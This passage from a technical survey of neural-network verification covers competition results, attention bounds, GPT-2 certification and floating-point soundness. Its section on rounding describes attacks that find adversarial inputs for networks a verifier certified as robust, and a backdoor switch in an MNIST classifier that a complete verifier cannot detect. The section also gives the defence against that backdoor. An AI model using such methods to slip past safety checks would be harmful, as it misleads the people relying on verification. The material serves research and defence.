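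Many of these queries no longer require splitting the problem into cases. SuperSimple, a minimal tool that Kaulen wrote as a baseline, settled 92 of the 186 without doing so. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN's linear bounds, and then tries an optimized version of those bounds.

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven problem sets. It shows again that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

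| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
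| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The time limit was 20 minutes on average for a VGG-16 query and 100 seconds for a CIFAR-100 or vision transformer query. The latter two sets also exclude images that simple linear bounds could already verify. Even so, a transformer with about 70,000 parameters was clearly harder to verify than some networks hundreds of times larger.

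Complete verifiers could not handle VGG-16 in 2019, so proofs for all 18 queries are real progress. The queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input numbers. The single-pixel queries are much easier than the size of the network suggests, because each neuron in VGG-16's first layer depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel affects only 9 × 64 = 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The 18 queries are also too few and too varied to give a certified accuracy for VGG-16.

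No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. This is only weak evidence that binarized networks are hard to verify, because 36 of the 45 properties are false, so at most nine could have been proved. The perturbation radii go up to 15 times the smallest one tested, and many of the larger perturbations evidently change the network's classification.

The competition also includes a simplified object detector, in which a much smaller network replaces most of the original one. The property to verify is that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object after any permitted change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of the 72 queries. Verification now extends beyond classifiers, but not yet to detectors of the size engineers use.

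### Memory as a limit

On large networks, a verifier can run out of memory before it reaches its time limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) studies this problem in the software library behind α,β-CROWN, which normally needs all of a network's weights on one GPU. In a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, the weights alone take up about 4 GB. Computing linear bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs raised memory use to 26.8 GB.

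They adapted two techniques that engineers use to train large models on several GPUs. The first splits both the weights and the bound calculations between GPUs. With two GPUs, each needed only half the memory. But to limit communication between them, the program used plain intervals for some of the hidden neurons, and the error grew rapidly with depth:

| Network | Largest error in the bounds |
|---|---|
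| 2 layers of 256 neurons | 0.00000006 |
| 4 layers of 256 neurons | 5.6 |
| 6 layers of 256 neurons | 792 |

The bounds were still sound, but errors of this size make them useless for most proofs.

The second technique stores each weight matrix in pieces and assembles it just before the program needs it. This gave the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. It also worked with branch and bound and produced a complete proof for a large CIFAR-100 network. However, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that during branch and bound, the slopes that α,β-CROWN optimizes for each neuron take up more memory than the weights, and splitting the weights does not reduce the slopes' memory use.

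### Recurrent networks

The early methods process a network from the first layer to the last, or from the last to the first. A recurrent network has no fixed last layer. It reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state h, for example by

hₜ = σ(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ + b),

where xₜ is the item at step t. The same weights W and U apply at every step.

An engineer can turn a recurrent network into an ordinary one by unrolling it, which means copying the recurrent layer once for each step. A layer of 100 neurons that reads 50 words becomes a network with 50 layers and 5,000 neurons, which is very deep by 2019 standards. Errors in the bounds pass from each copy to the next, as in a closed loop. The proof also holds only for sequences of that length. To cover sequences of any length, the verifier needs a set of states that contains the starting state and that no permitted input can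 make the network leave. Finding such a set is much like finding a barrier certificate.

Akintunde and colleagues took the first approach in 2019, unrolling recurrent controllers and encoding the result as a MILP. POPQORN, from the same year, extended linear bounds to recurrent networks, including LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which use gates to control what the state keeps. A gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, such as a sigmoid and a tanh. The product is a curved surface over two variables, so POPQORN encloses it between two planes instead of two lines.

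Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language processing. α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT all support recurrent networks, but none of the problem sets described in the 2026 competition report contains one, so the competition does not measure progress on them.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer represents each word, or each patch of an image, by a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers let the tokens exchange information. From each token, the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens i and j is

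sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d,

where qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the length of these vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/(exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + …).

The output for token i is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by aᵢⱼ.

In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, which is a linear operation. In an attention layer, it has to multiply two uncertain values. Suppose that q and k are single numbers, each between −1 and 1. Two planes bound their product from above:

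q·k ≤ q − k + 1 and q·k ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = 1, k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives exactly −1, but the first gives 3. At q = −1, k = 1, the product is the same but the two planes' values are swapped. A score is the sum of many such products, so a poor choice of planes can make its bounds very loose.

The leading earlier method always used the same plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. They write the smaller of the two bounds as

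U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are the planes. They then replace this ReLU with a line of slope α, which gives the mixture (1 − α)·U₁ + α·U₂. Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for good values by gradient methods, as α,β-CROWN does for the ReLUs in ordinary networks.

The tests covered ten classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, including TinyBERT, a small language model with four layers. For a one-layer transformer, the new bounds were about as good as the old ones. For a six-layer transformer, the new bounds certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large. In each test, only one word's vector could change.

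Softmax is the other main difficulty, because every weight depends on all the scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. Suppose the verifier has an interval for each score and must find the smallest possible softmax-weighted average of fixed numbers c₁, …, c_K. The paper proves that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval. Only K + 1 of the 2ᴷ such combinations need to be checked. The program sorts the tokens by c in increasing order, then tries every m from 0 to K, setting the scores of the first m tokens to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits.

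For example, take three tokens with c = 0, 1 and 2, and let each score lie between 0 and 1. The four candidates are:

| Tokens with the higher score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| the first | 0.64 |
| the first two | 0.73 |
| all three | 1 |

The exact minimum is therefore about 0.64. A verifier that bounded each weight separately would get only 0.47, because it would ignore that the weights add up to 1.

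Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested this bound on small transformers that classify handwritten digits from 16 patches. For a network that only distinguishes 0 from 1, the share of correctly classified images proved robust at ε = 0.03 rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. For all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also proved that no method can get a better bound from the score intervals alone, so a better bound must also use information about how the scores vary together or how they relate to the values.

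The vision transformers in the 2026 competition are a little more realistic, with two or three layers and accuracies of about 60% on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and vibecheck proved 111. A tool called Act reported all 200 as proved. Act's result may be unreliable, because the designers removed nearly all the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a verifier that wrongly reported every property as proved would probably get full marks on this set. Act also gave some wrong answers on other sets.

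### Language models

The largest language models in this line of work are two versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and GPT-2 medium, with 355 million. Most of their results concern the model's internal attention rather than its output text. Each attention layer contains several heads, which calculate attention in parallel with different parameters. The main question was whether a head still gives the most weight to the same word when every number in the sentence's token vectors changes by up to ε.

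Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that appear to detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences. At ε = 0.0005, they certified the first head on all 60 sentences and the second on only one sentence. At ε = 0.001, they certified the first head on 95% of the sentences. The second head attended to the expected word in only 36 of the unaltered sentences, which partly explains the difference. Still, looking at single inputs would not have shown how stable the first head is.

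A perturbation radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest vector that represents a different token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word with another.

The results for deeper layers and for the whole model also depend on an unproven error estimate, unlike the first-layer results. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the resulting error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, but this figure could still be too low, for the same reason as a CLEVER score. They describe all their certificates as sound and do have a provable limit on the error, but the reported figures don't use it. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is encouraging but not a proof.

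The method is already slow for GPT-2 medium, taking about 45 minutes per sample. It certified 41.1% of the cases, while a search for counterexamples left open that up to 90.9% were stable. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 1,900 times as many as GPT-2 medium. Guarantees for larger language models generally come from statistical tests or run-time monitoring, neither of which proves a property of the network itself for every input in a set.

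## Whether a proof holds for the network that runs

Nearly all the proofs described so far apply to networks that compute exactly, with real numbers. Deployed networks compute with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds the result of almost every operation. A property proved for the exact network can therefore be false for the deployed one.

### How rounding changes a network

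The standard format in machine-learning software uses 32 bits per number and keeps 24 binary digits. Above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it has no room for every whole number, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of addition then matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the software library and the processor. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran the same networks with five implementations of the convolution operation. The outputs usually differed slightly after a single layer.

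Rounding can break even an obvious property of a formula. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that a 32-bit program returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.9374999 for x = 15.000003. A verifier that assumes exact real-number arithmetic would correctly prove that SoftSign never falls, but the running code would violate that property.

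### Rounding in the verifier and rounding in the network

A verifier also rounds its calculations, and the resulting errors can produce a wrong bound or make it discard a case that contains a counterexample. Rounding in the network is a separate problem that would remain even if the verifier made no errors.

Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. After every 5,000 pivots, it substituted its current values into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt its current equations from the original ones using fewer pivots. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues said that this procedure increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness. The check also measured only the verifier's numerical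 errors, not those of the aircraft networks.

Unlike most other early verifiers, DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding errors. They round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so their own rounding errors can only make the bounds looser, and they also allow for rounding in the network. According to Jia and Rinard, this covers networks that compute each weighted sum directly. It does not automatically cover faster methods such as Winograd convolution, which rearranges the calculation to save multiplications and has larger rounding errors.

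### Adversarial inputs for networks declared robust

Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker could exploit these errors. They attacked networks that MIPVerify had declared robust, in three steps:

1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just declared the network robust around it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image within the perturbation radius that came closest to changing the answer.
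3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that image's pixels, staying within the radius, until the running network gave a different answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with all five implementations, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
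| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The darkened images lie almost exactly on the border between robust and not robust, so the success rate is weak evidence about ordinary images. It still shows that MIPVerify's verdict is no guarantee against someone who can choose the input.

Looser verifiers are somewhat protected from this attack by accident. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claim that the attack could exploit. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN with a network designed for the purpose.

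Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the errors stay within such a margin, especially if an attacker can choose the weights.

### A backdoor that the verifier cannot see

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, hid a switch in a network by exploiting the order of addition. The key neuron computes

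ω − ω + 1, with ω = 10¹⁷.

The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify passes the problem to an optimizer, which may add the numbers in a different order. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷, so an optimizer that adds the 1 before subtracting 10¹⁷ can get 0 and treat the switch as always off.

They attached this switch to the MNIST classifier for which MIPVerify had found an adversarial error of 4.38%. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch turns on and the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so an attacker can turn on the switch with a change well within the radius of 0.1. The true adversarial error was therefore 100%, but MIPVerify again reported 4.38%.

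Because a weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, Zombori and colleagues replaced it with ordinary-looking weights, spread over 20 or 50 layers, whose product is 10¹⁷. The attack still worked nearly every time.

Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%, but the two large weights no longer cancelled, and the difference between them was far larger than 1. About half the time, the random change turns the switch off permanently. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images.

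This defence works against one particular attack. Later researchers built backdoors triggered by the computer running the network instead of by the input, so the network behaves well with one order of addition or level of precision and badly with another.

### Testing verifiers for bugs

Verifiers can also be wrong because of ordinary programming mistakes. These are hard to notice on difficult problems, where nobody knows the right answer. Comparing tools doesn't reveal the error if they all wrongly report a property as proved.

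*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included two problem sets designed to expose such mistakes. One of them, SoundnessBench, has 60 queries, some with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. A verifier that reports a proof for a query with a planted counterexample must be wrong.

The other set, SAT ReLU, is a test based on the proof that verification is NP-hard. Its designer generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, then translated each into a small ReLU network using a construction similar to the one in the proof. The correct verdict is therefore known for all 100 networks.

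A verifier can also check its own bounds as it runs. ACT does this by passing sample inputs through the network and comparing the values inside it with the bounds. In the toy network, if the verifier had calculated a range of [0, 2] for h1, a sample value of 2.1 would reveal a mistake.

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. When tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it.

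Deciding whether a counterexample is valid was also difficult. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the constraints, which could change the problem. For example, the toy network satisfies the property y ≤ 2.00005, because y never exceeds 2 on the permitted square. But x1 = 1.00005, just outside the square, gives y = 2.0001. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, both a proof of the property and this counterexample would count as correct.

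In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and tools that reported a proof lose points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but tools that reported a proof lose none. The organizers acknowledge that rounding can still affect the result when an output is extremely close to the limit.

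A tool in the competition can correctly report that a property holds without having proved it. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if neither violates it. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. For large networks, NNV can fall back on a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Proofs that another program can check

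Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, because it may depend on a search through thousands of cases. Some verifiers, such as Marabou, can therefore produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

For a ReLU network, the proof consists of a list of cases and, for each case, weights for the linear inequalities, like the weights that give dual bounds. The checker confirms that the weighted sum of the inequalities in each case is a contradiction. By Farkas's lemma, such weights exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

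The toy network again has three cases. The verifier has to show that y ≥ 2.5 is impossible in each of them:

| Case | Weighted inequalities | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive, so y = h2 | 1 × (h2 ≤ 1 + (x1 − x2)/2), ½ × (x1 ≤ 1), ½ × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive, so y = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| both active, so y = 2·x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

Each sum contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The checker must also confirm that the three cases cover every possibility and that the inequality for h2 in the first row follows from the ReLU and the range of its input.

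Checking the proof does not require knowing how the verifier chose its splits or found the weights. The verifier can search with fast floating-point arithmetic, while the checker uses exact fractions and rejects any weights that do not work.

The storage space and checking time depend on the number of cases. Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits per network in its proofs of property 1, so a full record would need roughly that many sets of weights. The checker would have to verify these with exact fractions, but it would not have to repeat the search.

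### When an exact verifier is still wrong

A checked proof removes doubts about the verifier, but it still describes a network that computes with real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters, using a verifier that works in exact fractions and has itself been through formal verification. For each rival class, it checks that

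lead > L·ε,

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the top class's lead, as before, and ε is a Euclidean radius. L usually overestimates how quickly the lead can fall, so the check might have had enough slack to absorb rounding errors.

Rounding errors were too small to matter in practice for the ordinary MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Murray tested in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray found false guarantees only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found none.

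Murray then manipulated the networks, in the MNIST case by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel with real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors become large compared with the original signal.

Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, an attack found another image within that radius that the running network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false guarantees for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of its certified images). The true numbers may be higher, because the attack can miss some.

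### Adding rounding to the proof

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this problem. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the constant for the real-number network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding:

lead − D > L·ε.

Here D is an upper bound on how far rounding can change the result anywhere within the radius, not just at the image. Running the network once more in 64-bit arithmetic gives a tighter bound. The method must also rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format.

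The table shows the effect on certified accuracy. GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, is the comparison.

| Dataset | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
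| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The two tools use different distances, so each tool's two columns are best compared with each other. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding at every multiplication, and these allowances grow from layer to layer. The last column understates its rounding errors. With its standard 32-bit settings, GPUPoly certified almost nothing except on MNIST.

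The choice of networks probably helps Murray's method, because they were trained to make Lipschitz bounds tight. Both tools kept all their certified accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but could not certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's method also certified nothing for the manipulated networks, which is the safe response.

Murray's theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not. The method currently handles only fully connected ReLU networks and assumes standard rounding rules, which specialized hardware may not follow.

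Most leading verifiers do not account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV as assuming real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but it can also use a GPU, and it ran on a GPU machine in the 2026 competition.

### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs. General-purpose software verifiers model floating-point arithmetic at the bit level, so in principle they can analyse a network written in C like any other code.

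Manino and colleagues tested eight program verifiers on 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for the standard mathematical functions, but supplying code for them hardly helped.

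The tools improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the test set came out. The new version is now part of the main annual competition for software verifiers, which gives developers a reason to keep working on the problem.

Engineers can also avoid the problem by designing networks that use whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as they fit the format. Jia and Rinard give binarized networks as an example where verification can be both sound and complete.

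### Evidence for aviation certification

These details matter most where a regulator has to approve the software. For the 2026 competition, Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed three networks that estimate a component's remaining life from sensor readings. The company calls checks of correctness and robustness crucial for showing that a network has no unintended functions. Its queries test whether the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 readings change by 5 to 40%, whether it moves in the right direction as a reading rises or falls, and whether it stays within an expected range.

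Aviation already has rules for formal proofs about conventional software. DO-333 (ED-216 in Europe), a 2011 supplement to the main aviation software standard, lets formal analysis replace some tests if the applicant can justify that the method is sound, but it still requires tests on the target hardware.

By that standard, a verdict from a verifier that ignores rounding is incomplete evidence. Manino and colleagues add that ONNX, the file format used in the competition, does not specify how a network will run in enough detail to determine whether the verdict holds for the network that runs. An applicant would also have to bound the rounding errors of the final program on its hardware, and repeat the analysis if a new processor or library changed the order of the calculations.
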